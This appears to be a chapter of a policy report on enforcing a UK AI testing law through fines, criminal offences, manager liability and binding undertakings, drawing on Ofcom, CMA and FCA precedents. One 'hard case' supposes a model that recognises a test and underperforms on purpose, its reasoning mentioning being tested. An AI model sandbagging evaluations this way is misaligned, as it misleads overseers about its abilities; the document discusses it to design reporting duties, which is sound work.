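### The current maxima

Parliament has given regulators very different limits on the penalties they can impose. The table's figures for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), which describe the Bill as introduced. The Bill is still before Parliament. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' latest amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

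| Law and breach | Maximum penalty | For the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, including any daily penalty | Up to £2 billion |
| DMCC Act, breaking a rule or order | 10% of the group's worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of default (fixed penalty only for a conduct requirement) | £2 billion, plus £2.7 million a day where daily penalties apply |
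| DMCC Act, failing to comply with an investigation | 1% of the group's worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of default | £200 million, plus £2.7 million a day |
| Financial Services and Markets Act | No limit | No limit |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, ordinary duties | £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for some duties, £17 million or 4% for others, whichever is higher | £400 million or £800 million |
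| The same Bill, national security directions | £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, with daily penalties of up to £100,000 | £2 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £600 million |

The two DMCC rows come from sections 86 and 88 (*Amount of penalties under section 87*) of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. The exception for conduct requirements appears in Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table*.

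New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is less than the example developer earns in half an hour. The Bill's fixed daily penalty of £100,000 is also small, at under three minutes' revenue, whereas 5 per cent of daily revenue is more than an hour's revenue for a company of any size. Narayan told MPs in February that the Bill's ordinary penalties would be "more meaningful" and reflect the risks to society and the economy, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2026). Ministers could raise the maximum turnover-based penalties for breaching ordinary duties to 10 per cent by regulation.

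The definition of revenue can matter as much as the percentage. "Qualifying worldwide revenue" in the Online Safety Act covers only what a company earns from the regulated parts of its services (Wiggin, 2025). If a testing law counted only revenue from the model in question, a 10 per cent maximum would be zero for a model that had not yet earned anything. The law should use the whole group's turnover, as the DMCC Act does, with a fixed alternative like Ofcom's £18 million for developers that earn very little.

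The authority also needs to know the developer's turnover. Ofcom asked the provider of fapello.com for its revenue and never got a substantive answer. Larger companies find it harder to withhold this figure because, according to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), the measure used for the maximum penalty also sets the annual fees that fund regulation. If developers paid the testing authority a similar fee, it would have their figures before any dispute began.

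### What would deter the example developer

A company that cared only about money would obey if the fine it expected to pay were larger than its gain from disobeying:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the company ends up paying, *F* is the fine, and *G* is the gain from the breach. Suppose the example developer could avoid a 30-day delay by releasing its model in defiance of a standstill. It would gain at most 30 days of revenue from wherever the delay applied, which is about £49 million for Britain alone or about £1.6 billion worldwide. The lowest chance of payment that would deter the developer is *G*/*F*.

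| Fine | Delay in Britain only | Worldwide delay |
|---|---|---|
| £2 billion (10%) | 2.5% | 82% |
| £600 million (3%) | 8% | Impossible |
| £200 million (1%) | 25% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the fine is smaller than the gain, so the breach would pay even if the company were certain to be caught.

The company pays only if the authority discovers the breach, reaches a decision, defends it on appeal and collects the money. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the chance of payment is 66 per cent. That is far higher than the British case requires, but too low for the worldwide case even with a £2 billion fine.

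The maximum is also a poor guide to what a company expects to pay. Slaughter and May found that none of Ofcom's early fines under the Act came close to the maximum, though the companies were mostly small. If the developer expected a £100 million fine, the chance of payment in the British case would have to exceed 49 per cent to deter it. A 66 per cent chance would still be enough, but not by much.

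The estimates of the gain, £49 million and £1.6 billion, are probably much too high, because customers would keep paying for the company's older models during the delay. If the new model accounted for a tenth of a month's revenue, the worldwide gain would be about £164 million, and a £2 billion fine would deter the company if the chance of being fined were just over 8 per cent. But a developer that feared losing its customers to a rival for years might think it had far more than a month's revenue at stake.

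Critics of fines object that rich companies treat them as a cost of doing business. This can happen when a company expects to gain more from a breach than it would lose in fines, so the usual reply is to make the fine depend on the gain. When the FCA fines a firm, it first takes away any profit from the breach that it can practicably measure. It then adds an amount for seriousness, which it can increase if the total looks too small to deter. A testing authority could do the same, but it would need to estimate what an early launch was worth to the company. The company's own sales forecasts, obtained with an information notice, would be a good starting point.

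### Collecting from a foreign company

Ofcom has had great trouble collecting its fines. By early October it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from its head of online safety to a Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000, which is less than 2 per cent of the total.

Most of those providers were small and based abroad. Griffiths describes recovering the money as relatively straightforward when a company has assets in Britain. Ofcom gets a court judgment for the debt, and bailiffs can seize property to pay it. If the company has no British assets, Ofcom may have to hire specialists abroad to find out who owns it and what assets it has. Recovery then depends on whether a foreign court will recognise the British judgment.

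American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines, and the model law on foreign money judgments that most states have adopted excludes them. Companies can also sue the regulator. 4chan, an American message board, sued Ofcom in a federal court two weeks after receiving a provisional notice, according to Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom's first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*.

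Collecting a fine from the example developer would be much easier than collecting one from 4chan, because the developer has an office and paying customers in Britain. The office's contents wouldn't cover a large fine, but an English court can order someone who owes money to a debtor to pay the creditor instead. A British bank that owed the developer £5 million for using its models could therefore be ordered to pay the authority. The law should let the authority hold the American parent and its British subsidiary liable for the same fine, as Ofcom can in some cases, so that neither can say that the other owes the money.

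The developer might leave Britain rather than pay a £2 billion fine, which is more than three years of its British revenue. The authority could then collect only what the company already had in the country or was owed by customers here. So whatever the statute allows, the largest fine a foreign developer would pay is roughly what its British business is worth to it. If that were £600 million, fines could easily enforce a delay in Britain, but not a worldwide delay that cost the company £1.6 billion.

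Parliament could give courts more power to enforce fines. At present Ofcom can't get a court to block a site merely because its owner hasn't paid a fine, and Griffiths suggests changing this. A testing law could let a court order payment companies to stop handling a developer's British sales until it paid its fine. This would put more pressure on developers to pay, unless they had already decided to leave Britain.

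### Honest mistakes and irreversible harm

Fines may also punish developers for being wrong about something nobody could be sure of. Suppose a developer's engineers conclude in good faith that an update won't make the model better at hacking, so they don't notify the authority, and the update turns out to make it much better. A large fine would seem unfair. It could also do harm by giving managers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one could expose the company to a fine.

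Ofcom's guidelines partly address this by treating deliberate and reckless breaches as more serious and giving credit for preventive steps. A testing law could go further and fine developers only for things they control, such as skipping a required test or not reporting a result, and not for the result itself. A developer that ran the tests and reported the scores would not be fined for a wrong prediction. If it skipped the tests because it expected bad results, its good faith would be much harder to believe, and the authority could ask for its engineers' messages.

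The objection about irreversible harm is the hardest to answer. If the developer published the open-weight variant during a standstill, a fine that took as long as Kick's would come about half a year later and could at best deter other developers. The deterrence condition also ignores the harm, because it compares the fine only with what the company gains. If a developer gained £1 million from a release, the condition would require the same fine whether the release did no damage or £10 billion of damage.

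Civil penalties work particularly poorly against small developers. A start-up with revenue of £5 million could face a fine of up to £18 million under a rule like Ofcom's, but it couldn't pay much of that. Doubling the fine makes no difference to a company that is already close to bankruptcy. Fines also wouldn't deter founders who believed that everyone should have access to a model's weights.

The reply is that fines should serve only to back up an order that stops the release. Ofcom has found its own powers too slow for emergencies. Griffiths notes that getting a court to cut off a service is not especially quick, and suggests that Parliament might let Ofcom itself order a company to take urgent interim action.

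### Which breaches to fine

Fines work best against late answers and refused access. The authority can prove these breaches with dates and access logs, and the company can correct them at any time. A daily penalty suits them well because the cost keeps rising until the company complies.

Daily penalties would need to start sooner, though. Ofcom imposed Kick's only in its final decision, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill follows the same order for national security directions. Suppose the example developer is due to provide working access on day 5 and doesn't. The authority could issue a provisional notice on day 6, hear the company's reply by day 8 and decide on day 9. At £2.7 million a day from day 10, the developer would owe about £33 million by the end of launch day, on top of a fixed penalty of up to £200 million. Its British revenue over the same 12 days would be about £20 million.

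Civil penalties also suit missed notifications and late incident reports, since these breaches too can be established mostly from dates. A fine is a poor main remedy when a developer publishes weights during a standstill or honestly misjudges a model's abilities.

A fine on the company is also an inadequate penalty for a manager who deliberately hides a dangerous test result. Shareholders bear the fine, while the manager may already have collected a bonus for launching on time. The DMCC Act lets the CMA fine individuals up to £30,000, plus £15,000 a day, for obstructing its investigations, but the fixed sum might be less than a month's pay for a senior manager at a frontier developer.

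## Criminal offences and the liability of managers

A manager who hides a dangerous test result has more to lose if doing so is a criminal offence than if only the company can be fined, because the manager could go to prison. But criminal cases are slow, and any trial would begin long after the example developer's launch. An offence is therefore useful to the testing authority mainly as a way to deter dishonest answers.

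### Four offences a testing law might contain

A testing law might make it a crime to ignore a notice, give false information, destroy evidence or obstruct an inspector. Other regulators' statutes already contain versions of these offences. The table gives the maximum prison sentence for each in England and Wales. Courts can impose an unlimited fine, with or without a prison sentence.

| Offence | Online Safety Act 2023 | Competition Act 1998 | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 |
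|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a notice or an official's demand | Fine only for an information notice | No offence since 2014 | 2 years, as contempt of court | 2 years |
| Giving false information | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years if given to an investigator, otherwise usually a fine | 2 years |
| Destroying evidence | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years if an inspector had ordered its preservation |
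| Obstructing an inspector | 2 years | Fine only, or 2 years if the officer has a warrant | 3 months, for obstructing a search under warrant | 6 months |

Under section 109 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company that fails to comply with an information notice commits an offence even if the failure was unintentional. It has a defence if it couldn't reasonably have complied in time and has since done everything reasonable to comply. Under the financial statute, the test is instead whether the person had a "reasonable excuse", which leaves more to the court's judgment.

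Giving Ofcom false information is a crime only if the falsehood is material and the person knew the information was false or was reckless about whether it was. Being reckless generally means realising that an answer might be wrong and unreasonably taking the risk. The programmer's mistake that caused OnlyFans's wrong age setting would not meet this test. Under section 113 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the maximum penalty is two years in prison for a false written answer, but only a fine for a lie in an interview.

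The Competition Act also covers someone who gives false information to a colleague, knowing that the colleague will use it to answer the CMA. A testing law should copy this, because the engineer who records a test score is rarely the person who writes to the regulator.

The Online Safety Act's offence of destroying evidence covers only material that a notice already requires, and the person must intend to keep it from Ofcom. The equivalent offence in financial regulation applies earlier, once someone knows or suspects that an investigation is likely. They must also know or suspect that the document is relevant, and they have a defence if they can show that they didn't intend to conceal the facts in it. The earlier start would suit AI testing better, because a developer preparing a launch can guess that a notice is coming and delete its logs before receiving it.

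Schedule 12 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it a crime to intentionally obstruct an inspector or to fail, without reasonable excuse, to do what an inspector requires. If someone at the example developer's California headquarters cut off the London office's access to the test records as inspectors arrived, that would be a clear case of obstruction. But section 205 of the Act, which extends several offences to acts abroad, doesn't list the ones in Schedule 12. A prosecutor would have to argue that an engineer in California had committed the offence in London. A testing law should expressly cover obstruction from abroad.

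Ministers may be able to apply some of these offences to AI companies without a new Act. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets them extend Ofcom's information and enforcement powers to AI services, but only to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI in listed crimes. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have put forward draft regulations by then.

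### When a fine takes the place of a prosecution

Until April 2014, ignoring a demand from the competition authority was a crime. Parliament then replaced that offence with a civil penalty, and Better Regulation's *Civil enforcement of investigation powers* gives its wording. A fine is a more practical and proportionate response to a late document than a criminal trial.

The early fines were too small to worry a large company. In 2019 the CMA fined the guitar maker Fender £25,000 after a senior employee hid notebooks from its officers. The maximum fixed fine was then £30,000. The DMCC Act raised that limit to 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024).

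The CMA can now also fine people for lying, and the criminal offence remains available for the worst cases. Once the CMA has proceeded against someone for a civil penalty, that person can't be guilty of the offence for the same act.

Parliament kept the crime of ignoring an Ofcom notice but made prosecution a last resort. Under section 199 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a prosecution can begin only if Ofcom has issued a provisional notice and a final decision, and the company has missed the deadline in that decision. A fine for the failure, or a court order cutting off the company's service because of it, rules out a prosecution. On the timetable of the Kick case, a prosecution begun immediately after the final decision would still have been far too late for a 21-day launch.

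The same section also bars anyone from prosecuting a company's named senior manager for failing to prevent an information offence once Ofcom has fined the company for that offence. If a testing law copied this rule, a £200 million fine on the example developer would protect the manager who was supposed to stop the lie from prosecution. Parliament could remove the manager's protection and keep the bar on punishing the company twice.

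### How a company becomes guilty

To convict a company of knowingly giving false information, a prosecutor has to show that someone whose knowledge counts as the company's knew the information was false. Under the old rule, that person had to be the company's "directing mind and will", in practice usually a board member, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). If a large developer's head of testing lied to a regulator without the board's knowledge, the company could not usually be convicted.

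The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the rule for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the change to every offence from 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company commits it too.

A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business or in deciding how to run it. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) suggests that the term could include heads of divisions and senior project managers. The company need not have authorised the crime itself. According to Travers Smith's summary of the government's explanatory notes, the act need only be of a type that the manager was authorised to do, or that someone in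 that job would ordinarily do. Answering a regulator's questions would often qualify.

The example developer's head of safety testing would probably count as a senior manager. The company's lawyers might argue that testing isn't a substantial part of a £20 billion business, and no court has yet decided such a case. The company couldn't defend itself by showing that it had good compliance procedures or that it gained nothing from the lie.

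Being American wouldn't necessarily protect the developer either. Section 250 exempts a company only if all the conduct happened abroad and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. If Parliament applied the testing offence to lies told anywhere, as it did for Ofcom's information notices, the exemption would not apply. The DMCC Act's offences, by contrast, cover acts outside the UK only when committed by British nationals, people who normally live in the UK or companies incorporated there.

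Section 250 applies only if a manager has personally committed the offence. A testing law should therefore make it an offence for "any person" to give false information in response to a notice, not only for the company that received it.

Prosecutors also have fewer ways to settle these cases. A deferred prosecution agreement suspends the charges while a company pays a penalty and reforms itself, but these agreements are still largely limited to economic crimes. Slaughter and May expect that prosecutors may more often decide not to prosecute when the only alternative is a full trial.

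### How a manager becomes guilty

Suppose the example developer lied on day 3 when it said it had never tested the model with its safeguards removed, and its head of testing approved the answer knowing it was false. That approval makes the company guilty. The named senior manager who signed the response believed it was true.

That belief would not be a complete defence under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A named manager commits an offence if the company does and the manager "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. Those steps might include asking the testing team to confirm the answer in writing and checking it against the list of test runs. A manager who did both would probably not be liable, but one who signed without asking could face up to two years in prison. If the company had only ignored the notice, the maximum penalty would be a fine.

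A named manager also has a defence if they didn't know the company had named them, or if they had only just taken the job when the company missed its deadline. The manager needs only enough evidence to raise one of these defences, and the prosecution then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Section 202 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers other officers, whether or not the company named them. They are guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Connivance means knowing about the offence and letting it happen. The section would apply to the chief executive if they had read the test result and seen the false answer go out.

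These rules make managers responsible for the information their company gives the regulator, and only in some circumstances for what its product does. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* points out that the Act did not introduce "wholesale criminal liability for directors". A testing law should set the same limits, because managers would stop commissioning difficult tests if they could be imprisoned just because a test showed that a model was dangerous.

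### Discipline without prosecution

Financial regulators can end a manager's career without going to a criminal court. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a person needs the regulators' approval before taking a top job, and the firm must set out the person's responsibilities in writing. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can fine or suspend that manager, but it must show that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

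In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. He had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system, and the move locked customers out of their accounts. The fine was for a failure of technical oversight, which is much closer to a bad safety decision than to a crime.

Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, approved a letter from the bank to the FCA that misdescribed his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA decided that he had acted recklessly and banned him from senior jobs in finance. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and set his fine at £1.1 million. Recklessly misleading the FCA can also be a crime, but it is usually punishable only by a fine, so the regulatory penalties were probably worse for him than a conviction would have been.

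Copying this regime for AI would be difficult because developers don't need a licence. The FCA can ban someone from finance because firms that want to keep their authorisation won't employ them. A testing authority could refuse to deal with a dishonest manager, but the example developer could keep employing them in California. Parliament could instead let the authority forbid a developer that is subject to a binding condition from using that person for its British safety work.

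In August 2026, Baroness Morgan of Cotes proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The text published by UK Parliament would have let regulators fine senior executives personally if their company broke its security duties with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Executives could have replied before the regulator decided, and the amendment set no maximum fine.

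Baronesses Kidron and Ludford backed the idea of personal civil liability in the September debate, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. They cited the financial rules and the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, defended the Bill as it stood, pointing to its large company fines and to planned regulations that would require boards to oversee security. Board oversight may well improve decisions, but neither measure makes a careless executive pay personally.

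Lord Clement-Jones's shutdown amendment was harsher. It would have made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for a data centre operator or AI provider to break rules on installing shutdown equipment and practising its use. The clause required no proof of intent and offered no defence of reasonable excuse. But it didn't expressly make it a crime to ignore the shutdown order.

### How often anyone is prosecuted

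According to Osborne Clarke, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version of the new rules on company guilt by July 2026, although it had been in force for two and a half years.

Cases about destroyed evidence are uncommon, and the results are mixed. In 2016 the Serious Fraud Office secured the conviction of Richard Kingston, a former managing director at the construction consultancy Sweett Group, for destroying mobile phones during a bribery investigation. He was sentenced to 12 months in prison. WilmerHale's *Aim for the crime, shoot for the cover up* notes that an identical offence protects FCA investigations. In the FCA's first prosecution for that offence, over deleted WhatsApp messages, a jury acquitted the defendant in 2020.

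Ofcom fined Kick and the provider of fapello.com for ignoring its notices, and those fines ruled out prosecuting them for the same failures. The CMA also fined Fender over hidden notebooks, although concealing documents it has demanded can be a crime.

The Health and Safety Executive is an exception, completing about 250 prosecutions a year and winning convictions in more than nine out of ten. Most of these cases concern unsafe work, and few concern lying to inspectors. Its record shows that a regulator can prosecute routinely if it has trained investigators, a steady supply of cases and defendants in Britain. A testing authority that supervised a handful of mostly American companies would have few cases and little chance to build experience in prosecuting them.

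### Three hard cases

A developer may report a hacking score that understates the model's ability because the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose. If the notice asked for the score, the developer's answer is accurate. If the developer also wrote that the model couldn't break into a network, that statement is false. The model can't commit an offence, and the company has committed one only if someone there knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

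The answer changes if an engineer warned that the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, and a manager left the warning out when reporting the results. The manager then knew of a specific reason to doubt the score. A testing law could make such cases easier to prove by requiring developers to report any signs of deliberate underperformance along with the results. Omitting those signs would be a clear breach, although a prosecutor would still have to prove dishonesty or recklessness.

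A US authority could also order an American executive not to give the results to Britain, and the executive could not then obey both governments. Under Ofcom's rules, the company would have to argue that it was not "reasonably practicable" to comply with the British demand, and a court might not accept this. In civil cases, English judges can order a company to disclose documents even when foreign law forbids it, after weighing the real risk of prosecution there.

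A binding foreign order should excuse the executive, but a request should not, and the same rule should apply to the company's duty to answer a notice. The executive should have to reveal that the order exists, unless the order forbids that too. The defence should never cover a false answer, because an executive can obey an order to stay silent without lying. The authority could meanwhile treat the results as missing and extend the standstill, which would protect the public better than prosecuting someone who faces conflicting demands from two governments.

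A manager might tell an engineer in London to delete the logs of a worrying test after a notice has arrived. If the engineer knows that the purpose is to hide the logs from the authority, deleting them is a crime. English law has no general defence of following orders, and duress requires a threat of death or serious injury, so fear of losing a job is not enough. An engineer who thinks the deletion is a routine clear-out lacks the intention the offence requires.

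If a manager orders an engineer to delete logs, the manager is the more important defendant, and the engineer may be the only witness. Parliament could give the engineer a defence for telling the authority promptly, before it discovers the deletion by other means. That would encourage the engineer to save a copy of the logs and make it riskier for managers to order deletions.

### Is criminal liability worth having?

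The first argument for criminal liability is that the authority depends on information that only the developer holds. Even if officials run their own tests, a developer that lies convincingly about the model's version or its earlier results could waste most of the two weeks.

The next premise is that some individuals will gain by lying even when the company loses. This is plausible when someone's bonus or the value of their shares depends on a launch date. But this premise supports personal penalties in general, which can be civil rather than criminal. A fine of £1.1 million and a career ban will deter many people.

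Supporters of a criminal offence also need to show that the threat of prison would deter people whom civil penalties would not. Prison might deter a founder with several hundred million pounds, who could pay almost any personal fine. However, criminologists generally find that the chance of punishment deters people more than its severity, and on the present record that chance is low. A separate reason for an offence is moral condemnation. Deliberately hiding evidence that a product could help someone make a biological weapon deserves a conviction, even if convictions are rare.

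Critics reply that criminal liability would make companies less candid. TikTok and Fenix both reported their own errors to Ofcom. If their managers had feared prison, they might have spent longer with lawyers before doing so, or asked engineers not to write down their doubts. This objection is strong against offences that punish carelessness, as section 110 comes close to doing for named managers, but much weaker against an offence limited to deliberate lies and concealment. Parliament could also protect anyone who corrects an answer within a few days of learning that it was wrong, unless the original answer was a deliberate lie.

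The objection about enforcement abroad is harder to answer. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States generally covers only conduct that both countries can punish with a year or more in prison. Ignoring an Ofcom notice carries no prison sentence, so it wouldn't qualify. Lying to a testing authority might qualify if the maximum sentence were two years and American law punished similar conduct. Even then, the US government may not want to extradite a technology executive for doing what it wanted.

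An executive who never came to Britain could therefore ignore a charge, though they would risk arrest on a warrant if they visited the London office. The authority could insist that the named manager live in Britain, where a court could make them appear. But the example developer makes its testing decisions in the United States, and the manager in London might have no power to see the results or stop the company from giving a false answer. It would be fairer to require the company to name two people: the executive who controls the tests, wherever that person lives, and a manager in London with a legal right to see the test records before signing.

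## Legally binding undertakings

An undertaking is a promise to a regulator that becomes legally enforceable once the regulator accepts it. Some statutes call it a commitment, because in competition law "undertaking" can also mean a business. A British court may never be able to compel the American executive who controls the example developer's tests, but the company might agree to testing in an undertaking that the authority could enforce against its British business.

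So far AI developers have mostly made promises that are weaker than undertakings. A public pledge states what a company intends to do, and if the company breaks it, people can do little more than complain. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties plan to do together, usually without binding either. A contract is binding, and ministers could sign one with a developer without a new Act. But courts usually award the injured party what it has lost, and the government would struggle to put a figure on the loss from a missed test. A regulator can enforce an undertaking without proving a loss.

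### How regulators accept a promise

British regulators have several procedures for this, and in all of them the company avoids something worse by making the promise.

| | When a company can offer | What it hopes to avoid | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition Act 1998, section 31A | During an investigation, before the CMA decides | A finding that it broke the law, and a fine | At least 11 working days |
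| Enterprise Act 2002, section 73 | When the CMA would otherwise refer a merger for an in-depth inquiry | The inquiry | At least 15 days |
| DMCC Act, section 36 | During an investigation into a suspected breach of a conduct requirement | A finding of breach | Yes |
| FCA voluntary requirement | At any time, usually after the FCA has raised a concern | A requirement on the FCA's own terms | No |

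Under the *Competition Act 1998*, the CMA must tell the company what could happen if it breaks its promise. The CMA then invites comments, and Schedule 6A to the Act gives people at least six more working days to respond if the CMA proposes significant changes. Once the CMA accepts the promise, it has to stop investigating the conduct the promise covers. It can reopen the case if circumstances change materially, or if it suspects that the company has broken the promise or gave it false or incomplete information.

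If the company breaks its promise without a reasonable excuse, the CMA can ask a court to order it to comply. Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to fine the company up to 5 per cent of its turnover, plus 5 per cent of daily turnover for each day of default. For the example developer, the maximum would be £1 billion plus £2.7 million a day.

Under section 73 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the CMA must aim for as comprehensive a solution as is reasonable and practicable in merger cases. Companies propose undertakings by marking their changes on the CMA's *Template undertakings in lieu of a reference* (2025). If a company promises to sell part of its business and misses the deadline, an independent trustee may sell it at any price. An AI developer could similarly promise to postpone its launch by a day for every day testers lacked access.

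Section 36 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA accept a company's commitment only if keeping it would make the investigation unnecessary. The company must already be subject to a conduct requirement that it may have broken, so the CMA can't use this procedure where no rule exists.

In finance, a firm can ask the FCA to impose a requirement on it, and the requirement then binds the firm like any other. In 2021, Starling Bank agreed to a requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers, but it opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 of them. The FCA fined the bank £29 million in 2024, partly for this breach.

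### When a company wants to be released

In 2022 the CMA accepted commitments from Google about its plan to end support in its Chrome browser for third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. The CMA feared that the plan would help Google's advertising business at its rivals' expense, so Google promised to consult others on the replacement technology and not to favour itself.

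Google announced in July 2024 that it would no longer remove the cookies and would instead ask users whether to restrict them. It dropped that idea too in April 2025, and in May it asked the CMA to release it from its commitments. All 15 respondents to the consultation objected, and some pointed out that Google could change its mind. The CMA (2025) replied that its concerns had depended on a plan Google had dropped, and released Google in October.

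The CMA had no evidence that Google would revive the plan, so its decision was reasonable. The respondents' worry would be more serious with AI, because a developer could cancel an open-weight release, get out of its undertaking and publish the weights a month later. An undertaking on testing should therefore bind the company again if it revives a cancelled release.

### What developers have already promised

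On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among them. The other three were Inflection AI, Meta and xAI. More companies, including Nvidia, had joined by February 2025.

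The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported. They would tell the public how they did this, unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

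Under these promises, each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The signatories also didn't promise to give AISI models before release. They agreed to explain how governments were involved in assessing risks, "if at all", and to share more detailed information with trusted bodies such as their home governments, though for most of them that isn't the British government.

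AISI's access depends on separate arrangements. Four developers promised testing before release at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, but most were slow to provide it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The government later signed memoranda with several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

One agreement shows how little AISI could insist on. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published by the science department (DSIT), the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum lasts 36 months and is expressly not legally binding. It doesn't specify whether access comes before release, how long access lasts or whether the models' safeguards are off. The two sides also have a research agreement covering the monitoring of models' written reasoning and AI's effects on the economy, according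 to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. The release came without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported in April that Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models but wouldn't say whether it had submitted this one. Google took more than a month to publish detailed information about the model's safety tests, according to TIME.

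In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The signatories wanted the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing, and to give a specific timetable for its safety evaluations (MLex, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, 2025).

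A spokesperson replied that Google was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The company said it had shared the model with AISI, but only after the release. In evidence to MPs the following January, PauseAI UK (2026) cited this as a sign that voluntary sharing didn't give AISI the information it needed.

The critics had a good point about the purpose of the promises, since safety information is most useful before millions of people use a model. But Google had a plausible defence on the wording, which set no deadline for publishing test results and didn't require testing by AISI. Nobody had the authority to settle the argument. With an undertaking, a regulator could have demanded the report by a fixed date, and a court could have decided whether an "experimental" release counted.

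The Seoul promises have had mixed results. The original signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025, but a month later METR counted frameworks from only 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then. OpenAI applied its own standards when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the same month without submitting it to AISI, which the Seoul terms allowed.

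### Could undertakings be a bridge to a law?

In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI "on a statutory footing", according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). Undertakings could be a first step, binding each developer to agreed terms while officials worked out detailed rules for all developers.

This idea assumes that developers already accept the substance of those terms. They accept outside testing in principle, and four gave METR extensive access in early 2026. But the example developer could offer three days with the safeguards on and still claim to give "priority technical access". If Parliament made those words binding, a court would have to guess how many days they required. The authority would need to negotiate more precise terms, which developers may not accept as readily.

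Speed is another argument for undertakings, but they save much less time when they have to be binding. The CMA published proposed commitments from Apple and Google on their app stores on 10 February 2026, and they took effect 50 days later. Google's fair ranking requirement takes effect 14 months after Google's designation. However, the app store commitments are outside the statutory procedure, and the CMA acknowledges that their main drawback is that it cannot enforce them directly. Google's cookie commitments, which were enforceable, took eight months from the CMA's first notice to acceptance.

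Undertakings could show the authority how long tests take and which terms developers evade, and show developers how officials handle their secrets. The CMA expects Apple's and Google's reports to help it design formal requirements if their commitments fail. However, it can't vary a Competition Act commitment without the company's agreement. Linklaters' *Let's just wait and DMCC* suggests that the CMA rejected earlier commitments from Google partly for this reason, since it can revise conduct requirements more easily. Undertakings on AI testing should expire after a year or two, so that officials can use what they have learned.

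The biggest objection is that a developer has little reason to bind itself unless the authority could otherwise impose something worse. Apple and Google knew that the CMA expected to impose conduct requirements if their commitments failed. If Parliament created only a power to accept undertakings, the example developer would risk a £1 billion fine only if it signed. It might sign to improve its reputation or to prevent a stricter law, but the second reason is weak while Reynolds opposes a testing duty.

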